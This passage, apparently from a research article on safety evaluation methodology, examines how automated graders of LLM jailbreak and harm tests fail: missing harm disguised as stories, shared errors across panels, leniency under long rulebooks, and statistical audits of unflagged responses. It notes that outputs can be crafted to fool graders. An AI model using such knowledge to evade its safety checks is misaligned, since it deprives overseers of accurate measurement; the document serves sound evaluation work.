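On set D, the highest "comply" count was 77 of 900 (8.6%), so the rule abstained even though the fault was present. Of the 41 responses that the reference labelled "comply", Llama 3.1 8B identified 2, Gemma 2 9B identified 5 and Qwen3 8B identified 10. The rule therefore abstains when harmful responses are rare, as they often are in tests of well-protected models. With a larger sample, a minimum number of labels would make more sense than a minimum share, since 2% of 10,000 responses is 200.

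The check also works only if at least one grader lacks the fault. With only the three small graders on set A, the highest count would have been 64 (7.1%), and the rule would have abstained again. These graders come from three different developers, so choosing graders from different developers would not have helped.

A grader can also pass the check while missing almost all of one type of harmful response. Across sets A and B, the reference labelled 41 answers to requests with a fictional framing as compliant. Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 2 of them, while gpt-oss-20b recognised 37. Llama still passed because it recognised enough other compliant responses to keep its count above the limit. An evaluator could find this failure by comparing Llama's labels with a second grader's on the fiction requests alone, but not by comparing their totals for each label.

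### Human labels and changes to the rubric

Label counts show that graders differ, but not which is right. Bin Safi therefore asked four volunteers to label samples of responses without seeing the graders' verdicts. They rated 99 responses from set A and 89 from set B, and the results were weighted to represent the full sets.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance by human labels (95% interval) | 27.1% (22.0–32.2) | 28.2% (18.8–40.8) |
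| Reference grader, same sample | 16.5% | 14.9% |
| Highest of the eight graders, same sample | 25.4% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same sample | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The human labels are good evidence that the small graders missed real compliance and that the reference also under-reported it. All eight graders reported less compliance than the human labellers, so even the best of them may have missed some harmful responses. But the labellers had different instructions. They counted a response as compliant if it gave the person what they asked for, even if the information was brief or common knowledge, while the graders' rubric required specific and usable detail. This difference could explain much of the remaining gap between the labellers and the best graders.

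The labels were least certain on responses near the boundary. People agreed with the reference on fewer than half of the responses with the reference label "evasive". On samples that two people labelled, their kappa was 0.80 for set A and 0.70 for set B, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement with the reference.

Bin Safi found that three rubric decisions, all made after the first round of labelling, also considerably changed the share of set A that Claude Opus 5 counted as something other than a refusal.

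| Decision | Change | Non-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | | 42.3% |
| Count answers to the opposite, protective question as evasive | +8.9 points | 51.2% |
| Count an empty answer as a refusal if the model's reasoning refused | −0.8 points | 50.4% |
| Reconcile labels from three separate grading sessions | +8.2 points | 58.7% |

The first decision applies, for example, when a model explains how to protect card data after the user asked how to steal it. Together, the decisions raised the non-refusal rate by 16.3 points on the same responses, but raised the compliance rate only from 21.8% to 22.0%. An evaluator who reports only non-refusals could therefore mistake a change in the rubric for a change in the tested model, while one who reports only compliance is more exposed to the fault in the small graders. Bin Safi recommends reporting both rates with the full rubric.

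### When only the style changes

Researchers had already found that the form of an answer affects graders. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses people considered harmful. The table compares the original responses with the stories.

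| Grader | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: story | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 83% | 75% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 93% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 92% | 90% |

The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful responses when they were written as stories, which raised its miss rate by 24 percentage points. Its accuracy fell by only 8 points because it also raised fewer false alarms. The sample had 50 harmful responses, so the increase amounts to 12 extra misses and its exact size is uncertain. Bullet points had little effect on any of the graders.

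Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in the stories than in the originals. An evaluator who ran it alongside the HarmBench classifier would have seen them disagree and could have read the disputed responses. A panel of ShieldGemma and the HarmBench classifier would have given less warning, because both missed more harm in the stories.

Newer tests with *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from RAND, showed that changes in formatting, wording or length can still cause grading errors, even when the changes aren't meant to deceive. None of the four graders tested was reliable in every setting. People can also deliberately craft outputs that fool graders.

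### When graders agree and are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to test whether agreement between safety graders predicts correctness. The labels covered 6,642 responses from four models to 100 harmful requests, presented in five ways. People scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. They judged whether the model had tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work.

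Humans labelled only responses that one grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This saved a lot of work, since most jailbreak attempts fail. But harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed went unlabelled, so the data can't show how much harm all the graders miss. The filter also removed most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to grade.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders. For their main comparison, they selected 2,746 responses, half of which humans had labeled harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They examined three kinds of change.

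| What changed | Example of the effect |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak method | On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Tested model | On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B |
| Content of the request | Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests that graders handled best, well above the average for all 100 |

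AUROC is the probability that a grader scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With values this close to 0.5, moving the cut-off between "safe" and "harmful" would not have fixed the problem. The 70% is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose those requests for their high accuracy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* also found that graders did better on explicit violence than on advice in regulated areas such as finance.

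The comparison with a coin flip applies to responses that one grader had already flagged. The same graders would score much higher on a full evaluation because it would include all the obvious refusals. Developers usually report that higher score, but the flagged responses determine the reported success rate. In one of the study's comparisons, the jailbreak method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false flags.

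False flags matter most when an evaluator makes many attempts per request and counts any flag as a success. By the formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), if errors were independent, a grader with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly report at least one success in 90 attempts about 60% of the time.

Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a score that is 1 when all four graders give the same verdict, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split two to two. They averaged this score over the responses to each request and compared the average with the graders' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy, and on several requests the graders were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

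Three of the four graders were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other graders had misjudged. If the graders' errors had been independent, the two accuracies should have been about the same. Adding one of these three as a fourth grader would therefore seldom have exposed an error that the others shared. Some of the shared errors may be false alarms, since several graders could be stricter than the people who labeled the responses.

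### Longer rulebooks make graders more lenient

Instructions can also make graders more lenient together. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six graders check 500 conversations against 57 short rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each grader judged the rules one at a time, then gave separate verdicts on all 57 in one request.

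Giving a grader the full list of 57 rules, instead of one rule at a time, produced a statistically significant change in how often it found violations for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the grader. Almost all of these changes were towards leniency. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but not when given all 57.

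The researchers also compared each grader's verdict on the whole rulebook with its verdicts on the individual rules. If a grader finds that a response breaks any rule, it should also find that the response breaks the rulebook. These verdicts conflicted in about 10% to 30% of conversations when the rulebook had two rules and 40% to 80% when it had 57.

Some of that increase could come from false alarms in the separate verdicts. If a grader wrongly found a violation 2% of the time for each rule, and these errors were independent, it would find at least one false violation in 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57. In that case, the overall verdict might be more accurate. This accumulation of errors can't explain the changes for individual rules, though, because those are measured by comparing verdicts on the same rule. Without gold labels, the study can show that the rulebook changes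 the verdict, but not which verdict is correct.

Comparing two graders that both use the full rulebook could easily miss this effect, because all six graders shifted in the same direction. An evaluator can detect it with a single grader by also having it apply the most important rules one at a time. Every grader was inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations, even when the only conflicts counted were missed violations of the 20 highest-ranking rules and violations that none of the separate verdicts supported.

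A policy's wording affects graders' verdicts, as does its length. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four graders and found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning altered their verdicts about as much as changing its meaning did. Most of the graders were small, inexpensive models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

Liao and colleagues tried several remedies. Requiring a written verdict on every rule before the overall one made three graders more consistent and two less consistent. Stating in the rules which ones take priority helped Gemma 4 31B, and training that grader to match its own rule-by-rule verdicts reduced its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Such training makes a grader more accurate only if the rule-by-rule verdicts were right, and checking them requires gold labels.

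## Choosing a grader for a safety evaluation

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. For free-text answers, an evaluator has to choose a grader, and the right choice depends on how she will use the results.

### Start from the decision

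| Decision | What the grader needs | Errors it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The same error rates on every model | Many, if they are equally common on every model |
| Estimating a harm rate | Error rates that the evaluator knows | Moderate errors of known size |
| Catching rare severe cases | High sensitivity to severe harm | False alarms, as long as experts have time to read them |

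Rankings of similar models are the least reliable, because a small difference in the grader's errors on two models can exceed the true gap between them. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of ranks for each model. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. If three models have estimated harm rates in the ranges 1–3%, 2–4% and 5–7%, either of the first two could be the safest, and the third is last.

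Related test items, such as nine disguised versions of one harmful request, can also make a ranking look more certain than it is if they are treated as independent. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 groups of ten related tasks. Treating every task as independent produced at least one false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, and accounting for the groups cut this to 3.5%.

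An evaluator can use an imperfect grader to estimate a harm rate, or to certify that the rate is below a safety threshold, if she knows how often the grader errs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test and uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the grader's error rates.

The decision also determines which gold labels are most useful. For a harm rate, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use implies that the best split of labels is

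safe : harmful = (1 − *P*)√[*A*(1 − *A*)] : *P*√[*S*(1 − *S*)],

where *P* is the prevalence, *A* the false alarm rate and *S* the sensitivity. With a prevalence of 2%, a false alarm rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 80%, the ratio is about 21 to 1. Nearly all the labels should go to safe responses, because a small error in the false alarm rate affects 98% of the data. Lee and colleagues label a small pilot first, for example ten responses of each kind, to estimate the error rates that the split depends on. An evaluator who wants to catch severe cases should do the opposite and collect as many harmful examples as she can, since only those show what the grader misses.

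### Fix the policy, then screen the candidates

Before comparing graders, the evaluator should settle the policy and rubric and try both on odd responses as well as typical ones. Bin Safi's rubric had no suitable label for replies in which the tested model had garbled an encoded message. Given 100 responses to encoded requests, different graders counted anywhere from 49 to all 100 as something other than a refusal.

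People who think that many responses have no single correct label would add a second interpretation of the rubric at this stage. Experts can judge whether each response is harmful under a strict policy and under a lenient one, and the evaluator can then report a harm rate for each. This takes little extra time while the experts are already reading the responses, but much more if they have to return to them after a dispute about the policy.

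The next step is to screen candidate graders with checks that need no gold labels:

- run each grader twice on the same responses;
- rewrite some responses in another style and see whether the verdicts change;
- give it the most important rules one at a time as well as together;
- count how often it uses each label, within each type of request.

These checks can rule out a grader but can't establish that one is accurate. In Bin Safi's study, two larger graders, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, passed the label-count check on all four sets of responses. That makes them reasonable candidates but doesn't establish their sensitivity.

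Someone who relies on agreement would probably drop a grader that often disagrees with the others, and a latent-class model might also rate it the worst on the panel. A sceptic would first read some of the responses that only it flagged, because it may be the only grader that recognises disguised harm. An expert can read 30 of them in a few hours at most, and doing so could prevent a serious mistake.

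### Audit the responses that every grader called safe

Suppose a panel of graders labels 10,000 responses from one model. The graders all agree that 9,500 are safe, and at least one grader flags each of the other 500. Experts read all 500 and confirm that 200 are harmful. The harm rate is therefore at least 2%, but it could be higher because nobody has yet checked the 9,500 for harm that every grader missed.

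The experts then read 300 responses drawn at random from the 9,500 and find none harmful. If a share *r* of the 9,500 were harmful, the probability of this result would be about (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 1%. A shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on *r* at about 3/*n* when none of *n* sampled responses is harmful. The evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the 9,500 are harmful, but there could still be about 95 harmful responses.

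| | None remain | 95 remain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 200 | 295 |
| Harm rate | 2.0% | 2.95% |
| Panel sensitivity | 100% | 68% |

Panel sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that at least one grader flags, could be as low as 68% even though the audit found no missed harmful responses. If the panel had missed 30 harmful responses, experts doing an audit of this size would still find none of them about 39% of the time.

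A tighter bound takes many more labels.

| Random responses read, none harmful | Harmful responses that could remain | Lowest panel sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 68% |
| 570 | 50 | 80% |
| 1,300 | 22 | 90% |
| 2,700 | 11 | 95% |

The rule of three is a little too cautious for the largest audit, because the experts would have read more than a quarter of the 9,500. An exact calculation gives about 2,300 for the last row. An evaluator who wanted to certify a harm rate below 2.5% would need the audit in the second row, since 50 missed responses would bring the total to 250.

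If the audit of 300 responses found one harmful response, the estimate for all 9,500 would be about 32. The upper limit would rise to about 150, and the lowest panel sensitivity would fall to 57%. The evaluator would also have an example of what the panel misses and could search the remaining responses for similar ones.

She should fix the size of the audit in advance, because ordinary confidence intervals don't account for checking the result after every few labels and stopping when it looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 responses and checked the interval after each response. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a type of interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%, but it was wider on average.

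Reading every flagged response and a random sample of the rest gives a more precise estimate of the harm rate than reading the same number drawn at random from all 10,000. Suppose 30 of the 9,500 unflagged responses are harmful. With 800 labels, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for a simple random sample, which would also include only about 18 harmful responses.

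The four positions give different advice about the 9,500:

- Someone who trusts agreement would treat a unanimous verdict as nearly settled and spend the experts' time on the disputed responses.
- Someone who trusts latent-class models would estimate from the votes how many harmful responses remain. The audit can test that estimate. If the model predicts five, an audit of 300 should find two or more only about 1% of the time.
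- A sceptic would insist on the audit and report its upper limit.
- Someone who doubts that there is a single truth would ask about the 300 flagged responses that the experts rejected. If 60 of them are harmful under a broader policy, the known harm rate is 2.0% or 2.6%, depending on the policy.

The audit is worth doing on any of these views, because it is the only step that could reveal harm missed by every grader.

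### Estimate the errors for each model and correct the rate

The audit also provides error rates for individual graders. A grader that flagged 150 of the 200 confirmed responses has a sensitivity of 75% on known harm, but its sensitivity could be as low as 51% if another 95 harmful responses remain. Comparing a new grader with the panel on these 200 responses would be unfair to the new grader, because they exclude any harm that only it recognises. The experts should also read any responses it flags among the other 9,500.

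The evaluator needs separate grader error rates for each tested model, since one model's harmful responses may be easier to recognise than another's. She can use these rates to correct the share of each model's responses flagged as harmful, or she can estimate the harm rate directly from the audit by weighting each labelled response by the number of responses it represents. Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit as the default whenever the budget allows, with the panel's votes as a secondary analysis. Comparing five models at 800 labels each would take 4,000 labels.

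Some types of response may have no gold labels, for instance because nobody on the team reads the language. Ameur and colleagues allow the rate for such a type to be anything from 0% to 100%. In their example, 20% of an agent's runs were of an unlabelled type and the labelled types contributed 44.5 percentage points to its success rate, so the overall rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the grader's error rates on short runs applied to all runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is outside the range.

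An evaluator who can't afford gold labels can still report a latent-class estimate. Ameur and colleagues advise showing how the estimate changes as the assumed dependence between graders increases, and calling one model better than another only if evidence other than the votes limits that dependence.

These estimates no longer apply when the tested model, the attack, the rubric or the grader changes. At MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, the pass rate on a factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day after a vendor upgraded the model behind the grader. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the product itself had not become worse. Changing the test questions can also matter. In Bin Safi's first set, the reference grader classified 58.1% of responses to requests from one public collection as non-refusals, compared with 42.8% for another. Part of that gap came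 from the mix of topics.

### One strong grader or a panel

A panel helps find disputed responses, but an evaluator must also decide how to combine the panel's votes. The next table covers 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. The two ordinary graders each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 3%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.391 within each class, the figure from Kohli's panel.

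| Rule | Harmful responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary grader | 160 | 294 |
| Flag if either of two graders flags | 179 | 468 |
| Flag only if both flag | 141 | 120 |
| One stronger grader with a sensitivity of 90% | 180 | 294 |

The stronger grader catches about as many harmful responses as the two ordinary ones together, with far fewer false alarms. If gold labels show that such a grader exists, it is the better choice for routine scoring. If not, an evaluator looking for severe cases should use the "either" rule, and one whose experts are overwhelmed by false alarms could use the "both" rule, though it misses more harmful responses. In RAND's tests of automated graders, normalised errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points, so it matters a great deal which single grader is used. The best single-rubric grader did as well as non-expert humans in a small pilot,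 but that is a low standard for biology or cybersecurity.

For evaluators who do want a panel, the most accurate individual graders may not form the most accurate panel. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 graders on four datasets, more than 3.5 million panels per dataset. For both panel sizes on every dataset, some panels were both more accurate and more varied in their errors than the panel of the most accurate graders.

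A simpler search, which replaced at most two members of the top panel, raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points and variety by 24.8% to 56.0%. The graders it removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong graders were redundant because they made many of the same errors, so a weaker grader with different errors contributed more.

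The gain in accuracy is small, and some of it may be luck. Each dataset has about 1,000 items, so 0.10 points is a single item, and the improvement was measured on the same items used to search through thousands of panels. The tasks were language inference and toxicity, and choosing the replacements required gold labels. The result is still a good reason not to choose a panel by simply taking the top graders on a leaderboard. Adding more top graders did not help either. Going from the five most accurate graders to the seven most accurate lowered the majority vote's accuracy by about one point on two of the four datasets and hardly changed it on the others.

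### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when false alarms take up too much of reviewers' time. MagicSchool uses graders to look for problems in its products' output, such as unsafe advice to students, false claims or excessive praise. Over six months, the graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model confirmed 6% of them. A separate system handles live moderation, so these flags only determine what analysts read.

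The team made three changes to 21 graders:

- Most graders now judge a response several times, and it fails only if every run fails it.
- The team chose the underlying model separately for each grader.
- It edited the rubrics so that only clear failures count.

The rubrics needed editing. For example, under an old rule, the grader for excessive praise failed any response with three or more praising phrases close together, even if the response also gave specific corrections.

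Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

An analyst who had to read about 170 flags to find one real problem now reads about two. The two precision figures are not strictly comparable, because people checked all 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones. The team also used the same 2,482 cases to choose the new settings, so precision may be lower on new material. Neither problem is likely to explain most of the improvement, because it is so large.

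The evidence about missed failures is much weaker. The team wrote 570 cases, each with an unmistakable failure of one kind, and the new graders caught all of them. Each grader was tested on 12 to 79 cases, so the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ranges from 73.5% to 95.4% across graders. Those limits apply only to failures as obvious as the ones in the set, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the test doesn't cover moderate or borderline failures. The team also accepted graders for the most serious problems only if they caught every one of their cases, so any grader accepted for those problems would have a perfect score.

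Requiring unanimous runs is likely to reduce sensitivity to subtle failures. If a grader recognised a subtle failure 80% of the time and its runs were independent, all five runs would recognise it only 33% of the time. Real runs are strongly correlated, so the loss would be smaller, but nobody has measured it here. The team could do so with an audit like the one above. The new graders all left the same 2,410 test cases unflagged. If the team read 300 of those and found no failures, it could put an upper limit of about 24 on the number missed.

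The approach suits MagicSchool's purpose, but Rohlfs and colleagues say it would not suit live moderation. An evaluator looking for rare severe harm should be especially careful with one of their edits, which requires a problem to dominate the whole response, because one paragraph of working weapon instructions is dangerous even if the other ten paragraphs are harmless. MagicSchool did not apply that edit to any of its graders for critical failures.

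### What institutions disclose about their graders

The UK AI Security Institute has published a method for checking graders during an evaluation. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts each score from properties of the grader, such as whether it is a human or a model, and of the item. In a safety evaluation, one such regression would be

log-odds of a flag = baseline + tested model + grader type + (tested model × grader type).

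The third term measures whether the automated grader is stricter than people overall. The last term measures whether it is stricter on some tested models than on others, and this error matters most for a ranking. To estimate this term, the evaluator needs human labels for some responses from every model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 warns against comparing scores between multi-turn risk areas, because their rubrics differ. Policy experts read transcripts in each area to compare the model's behaviour with its predecessor's. In one cybersecurity test, Anthropic moved to a newer grader and reran the older models so that all the scores came from the same grader version.

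However, the card's section on harmful requests gives no sensitivity or false alarm rate for the graders. It reports that 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses to single harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt, with a margin of 0.73 points. If the grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the true share of harmful responses would be 3.8% instead of 5.3%, a difference of twice the margin. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% on the same test, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap between the models to responses about illegal drugs, often framed as harm reduction. A policy that allowed such advice might therefore narrow the gap considerably.

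OpenAI also gives no error rates for its graders in the safe completions section of its GPT-6 Astra card. It does explain that it built these tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI corrects for a known grading bias. Long answers to its HealthBench medical questions have more chances to meet the rubric's criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for length. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6 before the correction, and both scored 57.0 after it. Publishing both sets of scores lets readers see how much the correction matters, and developers could do the same for harm rates.

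Academic papers that report a comparison with human labels often base it on very few cases. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), one annotator labelled four features of 12 responses and matched the grader on 47 of 48 labels, or 97.9%. The grader matched the annotator on all four features in 11 of the 12 responses, and a 95% interval for that share extends down to about 65%. The tested model had already failed in all 12 cases, so the check provides no evidence about failures that went unnoticed.

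### What to report

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) points out that an attack success rate is not a property of the tested model alone, because it depends on the evaluator that decides which attacks succeeded. Readers therefore need to know how the grading worked. Bin Safi proposes eight items for reports on jailbreaks, including the exact grader, the full rubric and the number of times each grader used each label. With the results of an audit added, a report on a safety evaluation should include:

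- the policy and full rubric, with any changes made after labelling began;
- the exact version of each grader, the number of runs and the rule for combining votes;
- how often each grader used each label, for each tested model;
- how many responses experts read, how they chose them, and how many came from those that every grader called safe;
- who the experts were and how often they agreed;
- the counts of correct flags, false alarms and misses for each tested model;
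- the raw and corrected harm rates, with an interval that allows for the grader's errors;
- an upper limit on the harm that every grader could have missed.
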